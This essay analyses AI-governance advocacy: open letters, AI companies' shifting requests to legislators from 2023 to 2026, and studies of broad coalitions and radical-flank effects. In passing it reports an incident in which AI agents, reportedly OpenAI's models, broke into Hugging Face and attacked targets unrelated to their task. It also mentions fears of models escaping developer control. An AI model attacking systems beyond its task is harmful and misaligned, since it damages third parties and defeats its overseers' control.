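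The Future of Life Institute replied that it was also deeply concerned about present harms and had supported laws against them, including the EU's AI Act. It did not think people had to choose between addressing present harms and future risks. The letter's questions about propaganda and lost jobs come before its question about losing control of civilisation. But the institute also confirmed that the pause, the letter's main demand, would not affect products already on the market, so the critics were right that it would not help people whom those products were hurting. The audits, liability and watermarks proposed further down the letter might have helped them, but hardly anyone discussed those.

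Other critics suspected the signers' motives. Musk signed the Pause letter and announced his own AI company less than four months later. Fortune (2023) listed the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, among the early signers, and a halt to the largest training runs would have given both a chance to catch up. In 2026 critics instead suspected the leading companies of wanting rules that would keep smaller rivals behind them. The economists' letter drew less of this criticism, although the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, and Korinek, one of its organisers, sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, as CMS's *We Must Act Now* (2026) mentions.

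The charge of protecting incumbents only partly fits *Pacing the Frontier*. Limits on frontier development would fall first on the companies whose employees signed. Those companies could still benefit, because a slower race tends to preserve the current ranking, and spending less on the next model would help any company that is losing money. OpenAI also signed a Microsoft-organised letter that July urging the government not to restrict models whose weights anyone can download. A company can favour both openness and the option of a slowdown, but endorsing both letters does not show which it would give up if it had to choose.

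Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, made a simpler objection: "It is their company. They could just stop." The signers answer that a company that stops alone loses to less careful rivals. That is a fair reason against stopping for years, but it does not explain why employees asked their own companies for nothing, not even to design the tools together. Schulman said in his comment that he would like the laboratories to begin this joint design work before the government became involved. A reader of Mowshowitz's article argued that staff letters work best when they pressure managers, as when OpenAI's employees demanded Altman's return in 2023.

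The last common objection is that China would not wait. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work for the Future of Life Institute, use game theory to argue that it might. In a simplified version of their model, two equally capable countries each choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. Whoever wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, which gives both countries a payoff of −C. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later, which is worth 0.5. A country that breaks the pause is certain to win, but its expected payoff is 0.85 − 0.15C. If the catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, cheating is worth 0.70, which is more than pausing, so the pause fails. If it is three times as bad, cheating is worth 0.40 and neither country has a reason to cheat.

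Even then, a country that believes its rival is racing is better off racing too, since pausing would leave the danger in place and give up any chance of winning. The pause therefore holds only if each side can see that the other is keeping to it, which would require some of the verification tools that the employees requested. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for such a pause are limited now, but improving as governments take the danger more seriously. They estimated the 15 per cent risk themselves from surveys of researchers. A government that put the risk at 2 per cent would prefer to keep the pause only if it thought the catastrophe would be 24 times as bad as victory would be good.

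## What AI companies have asked governments for

Testimony, draft legislation and letters about bills have to be more specific than open letters, so they are a better guide to what AI companies want governments to do. OpenAI and Anthropic have the longest public record, and their requests weakened between 2023 and 2025 and strengthened again in 2026. A growing coalition can't explain either change, because each company was mostly speaking for itself.

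### From licences to relief from state laws

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that his worst fear was that the AI industry would do the world significant harm. He proposed a new agency that would license the development of AI above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. This was level 3 on the demand scale, because companies would need permission to develop such AI.

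The companies disagreed from the start. At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM argued for rules on particular uses of AI and against a new agency. Microsoft supported licensing, while Google preferred to divide oversight among existing regulators. In July, Dario Amodei told the subcommittee that AI might soon help many more people make biological weapons, and that new models should have to pass safety tests before release.

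By 2025 the requests had changed. The Trump administration had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI and invited advice on an "action plan" to keep America ahead. In its March submission, OpenAI stressed competition with China and suggested relief from state AI laws for companies that worked voluntarily with the federal government. Google also wanted federal policy to override state rules on frontier models. Anthropic wanted the government to keep and expand its ability to test models for national security risks and to tighten export controls on advanced chips, but did not ask it to override state rules.

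| Date | Company | Stated concern | Request | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI | Significant harm to the world | A licensing agency | 3 |
| May 2023 | IBM | Harmful uses | Rules for risky uses, no new agency | 2 to 3 |
| July 2023 | Anthropic | Biological weapons | Mandatory tests before release | 3 |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Losing to China | Voluntary cooperation, relief from state laws | 1 |
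| March 2025 | Google | Losing the lead, conflicting state rules | A national approach that overrides state laws | 1 |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | National security | Government capacity to test, tighter chip exports | 1 for its own models |

The demand scale doesn't fit the 2025 requests well because it has no level for asking a government to remove rules. Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, can make regulation stricter or looser overall, depending on what replaces the state laws. A national requirement to pass safety tests would be stricter than a state requirement to publish a safety plan, but a voluntary federal programme would not.

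Altman's change is the clearest case of moderation among the companies, because he was addressing the Senate both times. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI, though he had proposed something very close to that two years earlier. Amodei moved less. When the House of Representatives voted that month to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, he opposed the measure in the *New York Times* and suggested a federal disclosure standard instead. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

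### Two California bills

California offers a closer comparison because the same state senator, Scott Wiener, wrote two bills on the same subject a year apart. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 in September 2025.

| Duty on developers | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Kept |
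| Report serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Loosened |
| Secure models against theft | Required before training | Describe the precautions in the plan | Loosened |
| Withhold models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Be able to shut a model down fully | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | From 2026 | No | Dropped |
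| Publish a report with each new frontier model | No | Yes | Added |
| Send the state summaries of risks from models used inside the company | No | Yes | Added |

The penalties also fell. Under SB 1047, the penalty for a first violation that caused serious harm could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $100 million for a $1 billion training run. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The main demand went from level 3 to level 2, since SB 53 requires companies to disclose what they do about catastrophic risks but doesn't specify when they must stop.

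In July 2024, Anthropic asked for changes to California's SB 1047, including removing a new state regulator and most penalties that could apply before any harm occurred. The legislature made many of the changes. Anthropic then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill, though more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies publicly supported it. A year later, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had also opposed SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), but it and Meta welcomed the law after Newsom signed it. Some trade groups, including the Chamber of Progress, opposed both bills.

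SB 53, the weaker bill, gained one firm endorsement, from the company that had come closest to supporting SB 1047. Amendments in August 2024 had softened SB 1047 considerably, yet OpenAI came out against it a few days later. Softening may have mattered more to the governor. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report favoured transparency, so he could sign SB 53 as the result of his own process.

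In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei gives two reasons for having settled for disclosure. The first is that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed laws might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. The second is political. He writes that measures such as transparency were not enough but "have felt like all that was possible". His 2023 testimony makes the first reason less convincing, because he was willing then to require tests before anyone knew precisely what to test for.

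### Stronger requests in 2026

In the June essay, Amodei again compared AI with aircraft and cars, as he had in 2023. He now wanted outside experts to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. The government could block a model that failed.

Other companies followed over the summer. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an expert body whose tests would be voluntary at first and later be required for selling a model in the United States. Soon afterwards, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the employees' request for pacing tools.

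In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards", as Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Its proposed additions included monitoring models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development, according to Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. The cybersecurity proposal resembles a duty in SB 1047, a bill OpenAI had opposed two years earlier.

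In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment, incident reports and required pre-release evaluations of models (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). It also supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require audits of the largest developers. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the company's first support for such a federal mandate.

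| Date in 2026 | Company | Stated concern | Request | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control | Outside tests and power to block releases | 3 |
| July | Google DeepMind | AI approaching human ability at all tasks | Tests, voluntary and later compulsory | 2, then 3 |
| August | OpenAI | Recent incidents | Monitoring and security duties in California | 2 to 3 |
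| September | OpenAI | Risks of more capable models | Evaluation before release | 2 to 3 |
| September | Anthropic | AI improving itself, agents out of control | Evaluators inside companies, limits on the rate of progress | 3 |
| November | Anthropic | The same | Power to block training, a wait before AI helps build its successor | 3 |
| November | OpenAI | AI beyond human understanding | Shared limits on capability, with proof of safeguards at each threshold | 3 |

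Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons he changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet.

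Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic committed to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

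*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman agreed within hours and that Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the direction. That backing committed Hassabis and Musk to little. The leading companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September, but it was voluntary, and Congress had passed nothing by December.

### The leaked bill

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft put Anthropic's June proposals into legal language and was much more cautious than Amodei's essays.

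Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would have to consider how an order would harm the developer. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode objected that the text did not also tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

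The draft would have overridden SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. It required outside evaluators but let them certify themselves and take payment from the companies. Hashim judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, though better on security and on the risks of automated AI research. Amodei's June essay and the bill are both level 3 in requesting power to block a model, so the scale doesn't capture most of this difference, which is in how hard the power would be to use.

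Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics in a statement reprinted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because the pacing ideas were too new to put into legal language, and that the damage thresholds came from California law. He also said some members of Congress would not support any bill that did not limit regulation somewhere, so the company had to offer them something on state laws. He promised clearer language on preemption and said the bar for blocking a model should not be so high that the government would never block one.

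Mowshowitz was unpersuaded because he thought some failures would be irreversible, so the government must be able to withdraw a dangerous model first and argue in court afterwards. He noted that officials had already done roughly this to Anthropic's Fable 5 model without a formal procedure. That gave Anthropic a reason to want protection from arbitrary orders, but a company can want such protection for its own sake as well as the public's.

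### The November plan and "regulatory capture"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of frontier AI development generally. Under this law, the government could block training as well as releases. After building a much stronger model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one.

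Suppose each new model takes 120 days to build with help from the one before, so a company produces about three generations a year. A 75-day wait would reduce that to just under two. If AI then cut the building time to 30 days, the company could produce 12 generations a year without a wait and between three and four with one. The rule would therefore restrain a company more as automation sped up its work. This assumes that each model depends on the one before. If a company could improve its models by other means during the wait, the rule would slow it less.

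Anthropic adopted its own wait of only 14 days and postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks (Parekh (2026), in *AI*). In the second version of the example, a 14-day wait would still allow about eight generations a year. Anthropic may have stopped short of 60 to 90 days because 14 is the most it will give up alone, or because it thinks a longer wait would make it fall behind.

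Amodei still opposed a general pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits would be great, and he believed that developers could build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they could not. He asks for much less than the Future of Life Institute does, although both now want limits on AI improving itself.

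David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies were asking for rules they could afford and start-ups could not. He called the requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and said they would not suit the many small custom models that businesses use. Economists usually use "regulatory capture" slightly differently, for a regulator that serves the industry it oversees.

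The arithmetic supports him if the rules cover every company. A safety programme costing $5 million a year would use 0.025 per cent of a $20 billion company's annual revenue, but half the revenue of a company that earns $10 million. But a law can exempt small firms. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the same programme would cost them less than 1 per cent of that revenue. The FRONTIER Act also varies its requirements with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

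Exemptions create a different problem, because small models that anyone can download and alter may also be dangerous, as VandeHei and Allen note. Extending the law to those models would bring back the costs Sacks described. His charge is strongest against a law that covers small developers and fairly weak against one that burdens only the companies asking for it. Even under the second kind of law, large companies could gain if they helped choose the evaluators or wrote the tests around their own methods.

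### Political spending and lobbying records

Companies also spend on elections, sometimes in ways that seem to conflict with their public requests. Stan (2026) reports in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections) backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were campaigning for a national framework to override state rules. Meanwhile, OpenAI was asking California to toughen its law. In November, Brockman co-wrote OpenAI's memo calling for shared limits on superintelligence.

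These positions are compatible if OpenAI wants one strict national law and sees state laws as a way to get it. It said in August that states could move in a compatible direction and provide the basis for a national standard, an approach it called "reverse federalism". But a super PAC that defeats supporters of state laws also reduces the pressure for a strict national law. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

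Federal lobbying reports are not enough to establish what either company wants. Each quarter, they list roughly how much an organisation spent, who lobbied for it, which bills they discussed and which parts of government they contacted, but they do not have to include whether the lobbyists supported a bill or what changes they requested. Two companies could report the same work on the FRONTIER Act while one tried to strengthen the audits and the other tried to remove them. OpenAI's reported spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, which shows that Washington had become more important to it, but the total also covers subjects such as energy and copyright. The reports also leave out lobbying in the states and donations to super PACs, which appear in separate election filings.

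When internal documents become available, they reveal more than public statements. In 2023 *Time* published a paper in which OpenAI had argued to EU officials that its general-purpose models should not automatically count as high-risk, while Altman was publicly calling for strong regulation. The draft bill of 2026 was equally informative. Leaks are a biased sample, though, because people are more likely to pass on embarrassing documents.

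### Interest, opportunity or belief

Political opportunity, meaning a change in what the government was likely to accept, is a better explanation than changed beliefs about the danger for why the requests weakened between 2023 and 2025. Models became more capable over those two years, and none of the companies announced that the risks had shrunk. But the new administration disliked regulation, and companies that wanted its help with energy and chip policy had little reason to ask for a licensing agency. Amodei's remark about what had felt possible supports this explanation, although he may also have wanted to excuse a weak position.

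Opportunity explains less of the rise in 2026. The most ambitious calls of September came before the midterm elections, in which Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, as Parekh notes. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that officials were losing patience with AI leaders, and Terry (2026) found in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic. However, a company that expects stricter state laws has reason to propose a national one early, and some of what OpenAI and Anthropic did is consistent with that motive.

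*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) offers commercial interest as an explanation. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares to the public, so it might have welcomed a rule that preserved its lead. That does not explain why Altman, whose company was behind, agreed so quickly. Nor does it explain the change over time, because both companies had investors and rivals in 2025 too. Anthropic's share price rose about 8 per cent on the day of the November essay, but it had fallen sharply the week before, so the rise is weak evidence that the plan would raise profits. Commercial interest is a more convincing explanation of the leaked bill, where particular clauses protected the developer.

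The best evidence that the companies' beliefs changed is the timing of their requests. OpenAI opposed SB 53 as a bill and welcomed it once it was law, but asked for a stronger version only after its own models had broken into another company. According to Axios, Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that OpenAI had paused model training because of it. Anthropic's position changed less, since it had already asked for binding tests in June, before the incident, citing the hacking ability of its own Mythos model.

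Amodei's beliefs may have changed less than his requests did. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are far more informative, so he now thinks even an extra year or two would be valuable. By this account, he always supported slowing down once researchers could make good use of the time. This is plausible, but he published it only after he had changed his request, and an outsider in 2023 could not have predicted from his testimony when he would begin to support a slowdown.

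## Statistical studies of broad coalitions and radical flanks

Federal lobbying reports reveal little about what any one AI company wants, but political scientists can use thousands of them to study forgotten campaigns. This corrects some of the bias from choosing famous cases. Other researchers have compared coalitions that comment on draft regulations, or measured how the public reacts to radical and moderate protesters. Few if any of these coalitions and protesters were technologists, so the results may not fully apply to technologist coalitions.

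### The advantage of defending existing policy

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) built the best-known sample for *Lobbying and Policy Change*. They drew organisations at random from lobbying reports, with more active organisations more likely to be chosen, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue they had worked on. This gave them 98 issues, ranging from permanent trade relations with China to Medicaid payments for social workers in nursing facilities. They divided the participants in each issue into "sides", usually two, and followed events for about four years. They found 214 sides and 2,221 advocates, about 40 per cent of whom were government officials.

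About 60 per cent of the campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. According to Endeavors, a University of North Carolina magazine, the side with more lobbyists, more political donations and a bigger budget won only half the time. One of the best single predictors of success was defending existing policy.

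Money may matter more than those figures suggest. If wealthy groups won favourable policies years ago, they now only have to defend them, and their success will appear in the data as an effect of the status quo rather than of money. Baumgartner told Endeavors that the political system is biased toward the wealthy. The study also provides only limited evidence about coalitions, because a side includes everyone who wanted the same outcome, even people who never spoke to each other.

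The status quo advantage complicates any comparison of the technologist cases. The biologists who lobbied Congress in 1977 were defending guidelines that NIH had already issued, while the campaign against killer robots needed governments to create a treaty. The biologists would probably have had better odds even if the two groups had been equally skilful and moderate.

### When breadth helps

A broad coalition could succeed more often than a narrow one with the same budget. *When Diversity Works* (Junk 2019) argues that when business associations and campaign groups make a joint request, policymakers can infer that different interests agree. But such partners are harder to coordinate and can damage each other's reputations. Across 50 issues in five European countries, Junk found that diverse coalitions were more likely to succeed than coalitions of similar groups on prominent issues, but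 less likely on issues that attracted little attention.

If this finding holds, a small group of specialists would suit an obscure technical question, such as how many seismic stations a test ban needs, and a mixed coalition would do better in a public fight over AI. However, 50 issues is a small sample for separating the effect of attention from everything else that makes an issue prominent. Groups also choose their partners, so a coalition may be diverse because its cause was already winning.

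The political scientist Geoffrey Lorenz studied an earlier stage, when committees of the US Congress decide which bills to consider. He used organisations' positions on more than 4,700 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014. Committees were more likely to consider a bill if its supporters came from many different industries and causes. Large coalitions of similar organisations had no such advantage, and neither did coalitions that gave a lot to election campaigns. Lorenz's explanation is that committee leaders want to know whether a bill is viable before they spend time on it. He applies this explanation to a divided Congress in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*. Diverse support was more strongly associated with consideration when information about viability was more valuable, for example when different parties controlled different parts of government.

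This sample is much larger than Junk's, but the study counts a bill as successful once a committee takes it up, and most of the work of passing a law comes after that. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since organisations have more reason to announce their support for a bill if they have heard that the committee is about to consider it.

Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, studied comments that several organisations signed together on nearly 350 rules proposed by federal agencies between 2005 and 2015. Agencies write these detailed rules after a law has passed and invite comments on the drafts. They favoured recommendations from coalitions that combined different kinds of organisations, but not those from bipartisan or business-dominated coalitions. This suggests that a coalition's influence on agencies depends on the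 kind of diversity it has, and that a letter signed by both Republicans and Democrats might impress a journalist more than an agency. However, the coalitions were responding to drafts that agencies had already written, so their most ambitious requests may have had no chance from the start.

None of this work shows that broad coalitions always have narrower aims. *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking* (Dwidar 2021) examined groups that represent women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor. Such groups often neglect constituents who face several disadvantages at once, but they were more likely to take up these constituents' interests when they lobbied in coalitions. Sharing the cost or risk with partners can evidently make a group willing to ask for something it would not ask for alone.

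### The problem of the trimmed request

Most of these studies measure whether a coalition got what it asked for but not how much it asked for, a flaw that is especially serious for research on moderation. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, takes a random sample of agency rules and explicitly codes whether each coalition got the outcome it sought. A coalition that trims its request before submitting it will therefore look more successful, even if it changes policy less.

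An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Ten governments are each willing to require a different number of safety tests for AI models, from one to ten, no matter who asks. A narrow coalition asks each government for eight tests. A broad coalition, which includes some reluctant companies, asks each for four.

| | Narrow coalition, asks for 8 | Broad coalition, asks for 4 |
|---|---|---|
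| Governments that grant the whole request | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Average tests required, if governments can grant part of a request | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Average tests required, if governments must accept all of it or nothing | 2.4 | 2.8 |

A researcher who counted successes would conclude that breadth more than doubles a coalition's chances, although it has no effect in this example. The success rates also don't show whether trimming the request was wise. If governments can grant part of a request, the broad coalition gave up almost two tests per country by asking for less, but if they must accept or reject the whole request, the smaller one achieves slightly more.

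Real decisions mix amendment with yes-or-no choices. California's legislature could amend SB 1047 freely, but the governor had to sign or veto the whole bill. A coalition has reason to start with high demands if it expects amendments and to trim them if it expects a veto, so the best level of demand may change during a single campaign.

The flaw affects some studies more than others. Everyone in Lorenz's data took a position on the text of a bill, which limits the problem, but a sponsor may have weakened that text beforehand to attract varied supporters. Part of the status quo advantage that Baumgartner and colleagues found may have the same source, because a side that wants no change is making the smallest request possible. The bias can also work in the opposite direction, since a coalition that asks for a ban as an opening bid but privately hopes for limits will count as a failure when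 it gets them.

Researchers could reduce the bias by recording what each member wanted before joining, coding the joint request on the same scale, and measuring how far policy moved. The last two steps are laborious but possible. Members' original wishes are much harder to recover, for the same reasons that private positions are hard to establish in the four cases.

### Do radicals help moderates?

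Studies of radical flanks avoid part of this problem because many of them hold the moderates' request constant and vary only the other groups that appear alongside them. The earliest data do not have that advantage. Haines's *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970* compared the outside income of seven civil rights organisations, from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee. The moderates' income generally rose from 1957, and the whole movement's income rose sharply in the 1960s. After 1965, the income of the two most radical groups fell. Haines concluded that radicals had helped to increase the moderates' income.

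This evidence is suggestive at best. Morgan points out that 46 per cent of the income data are estimates or missing. The data omit the Black Panthers and the Black Muslims, who are important to the argument. A growing movement might also have attracted both donors and radicals without either attracting the other. Haines's evidence from legislation bears more directly on demands. The civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965 met long-standing requests of the moderate organisations, so if the radicals helped, they helped groups whose demands had changed little.

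Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, used experiments to separate radical tactics from radical demands, which real movements usually combine. In one experiment, 1,656 people read about an invented climate group. It wanted to end fossil fuel use either over 15 years or within one year, and its members either marched peacefully or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars. All participants then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated their support for it on a 100-point scale.

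| First group's demand | Support for the moderates if the first group marched | Support if it used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| End fossil fuel use over 15 years | 68.4 | 73.5 |
| End it within a year | 70.2 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderates by about four points on average. The stricter demand changed it by about half a point, which could easily be due to chance. An experiment on animal rights with 1,116 participants gave similar results, except that a radical demand made people identify slightly more with the moderates without supporting them more. In both experiments, the gain from radical tactics was about 0.14 standard deviations, which is small compared with the variation among participants.

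The radicals themselves lost support. In the animal rights experiment, support for them on a seven-point scale was 3.0 if they used radical tactics, such as blockades, and 3.9 if they did not. It was 2.5 if they wanted to end all human consumption of animals, and 4.5 if they wanted better farms and less meat-eating. The stronger demand therefore reduced support for the radicals more than the blockades did, and it did almost nothing to increase support for the moderates.

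Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that reading about two groups in quick succession may exaggerate the contrast between them. Later experiments have been less favourable to the theory. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes one with 8,001 French citizens, in which disruptive or destructive protest did not increase support for a more moderate group. Such protest also reduced support for climate policies such as a carbon tax, with larger reductions for more extreme protest. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two smaller experiments. In the second, according to Faunalytics' *The Influence Of Radical Flanks On Social Movement Support*, support for the radicals fell relative to support for the moderates, whose own gain was not statistically significant.

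Moderates' behaviour may explain some of the disagreement. In an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, a radical flank increased support for a moderate group only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions instead of endorsing them. Robnett, Glasser and Trammell (2015), in *Waves of Contention*, found that timing also mattered. Radicals did not help while the state was heavily repressing a movement that was still growing or at its peak. Moderates benefited from distancing themselves from radicals later, once activism had peaked or won concessions and the repression had stopped.

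### A real protest and its aftermath

Invented groups are a poor substitute for organisations that people have known for years. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab, a research organisation that knew the dates in advance, had the pollster YouGov survey 1,741 people just before the protest and 1,415 of them again afterwards. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) published the results in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*.

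Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental organisation, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased more also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, but the link was weak. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point was associated with 0.09 points more support. Multiplying these gives about 0.02 points, roughly a third of the 0.06-point average rise in support. Even if the whole link is causal, something else probably produced most of the increase.

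The obvious candidate is the COP27 climate summit, which overlapped with the protest. The summit might also explain the link, if people who followed it in the news heard more about both organisations. The researchers reply that if climate news in general were responsible, awareness of Just Stop Oil should also have been associated with greater support for climate policies, and it was not. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because people can come to like an organisation they have read about without changing their minds about policy.

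The protest's failure to raise support for policy also fits poorly with the theory. Support for climate policies rose overall, but people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil showed no extra increase, and the estimate for them was slightly negative. A moderate organisation can therefore gain supporters even when the protest wins none for its policies. There was also weak evidence that the protest hardened opinion on both sides.

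Backlash against the cause itself seems less common than critics of protest expect, despite the French result. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two studies, with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, which found no evidence that disruptive tactics reduced support for the wider climate movement, though the tactics could alienate people from the activists. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (2026) concludes that the group did not turn the public or policymakers against Net Zero, Britain's goal of ending its net greenhouse gas emissions. It found the effects on the climate movement's popularity and on state repression harder to judge.

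Effects on moderates may also be brief and depend on the audience. For *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) used a language model to code 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. When coverage of the radical group Last Generation increased over a 30-day period, articles became more favourable to the moderate group Fridays for Future than would be predicted from its own coverage. Comments at left-leaning outlets also became more favourable, while those at right-leaning outlets became less so. The gains did not last over longer periods. People who comment on news sites are not typical of the public, but the split suggests that an average effect near zero can hide opposite effects on different audiences.

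### Officials as the audience

Most of these experiments and surveys measure public opinion, but a technologist coalition usually needs to persuade a small number of officials. *The Radical Flank Revisited* (Grandy and Hiatt, 2023) studies a closer case, the opposition to new American hydroelectric plants from 1987 to 2019, in which environmentalists, anglers and hunters tried to stop regulators from granting companies licences. The combination of radical and moderate tactics hurt the companies where regulators had wide discretion but helped them where regulators had little.

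Grandy and Hiatt argue that regulators with wide discretion have to answer to the public for their choices. Protest threatens their reputation, and a formal objection from a moderate group gives them a reasonable way to respond. The study covers one industry, and activists may have chosen their tactics partly based on which plants they thought they could stop. But if this explanation is right, a radical flank should help technologists most with an agency that can write its own rules, and least with officials carrying out detailed instructions, such as a Russian delegate with no authority to accept negotiations.

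Olzak and Ryo (2007), in *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement*, also measured policy outcomes, using data on 292 national black organisations from 1955 to 1988. They measured diversity of goals as the chance that two organisations picked at random had different goals, and diversity of tactics in the same way. If 90 of 100 organisations share one goal and the other ten share another, the chance is 18 per cent. If they divide evenly, it is 50 per cent. More varied goals went with more protest, while more varied tactics went with a greater likelihood of winning the desired policy. This roughly agrees with the experiments, which also gave tactics the larger role. But diversity has only one value for each year, so the study compares a few dozen years in which much else was changing.

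### From interest groups to technologists

Breadth means something different for an open letter than for a lobbying coalition. Researchers such as Lorenz count organisations, and by that standard the 1,324 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were a large but homogeneous group, because most worked for a few similar companies. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, with its unions, churches and political groups, was much more diverse. Lorenz's results suggest that a congressional committee would be more likely to consider the declaration, even though it asked for more.

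That prediction does not account for the companies' own influence. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Corporate Lobbying Can Undermine Governance Rulemaking* (2025) found that public companies' comments had disproportionate influence on rules that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was writing to protect shareholders. Dwidar's finding that agencies do not favour business-dominated coalitions suggests otherwise, although it covers only joint comments, across many agencies. If frontier companies have similar influence over AI rules, adding them to a coalition could help it whether or not they make it more diverse. But they could also use that influence to weaken the rules, as the companies in the shareholder study did.

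*Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress* (2013) proposes that legislators and their staff save effort by judging a coalition's credibility instead of the content of its claims. If so, a coalition led by Nobel laureates may not need to trim its request as much as an ordinary interest group would. But a demand that officials regard as extreme may damage the coalition's credibility, as the critics of stronger AI letters fear.

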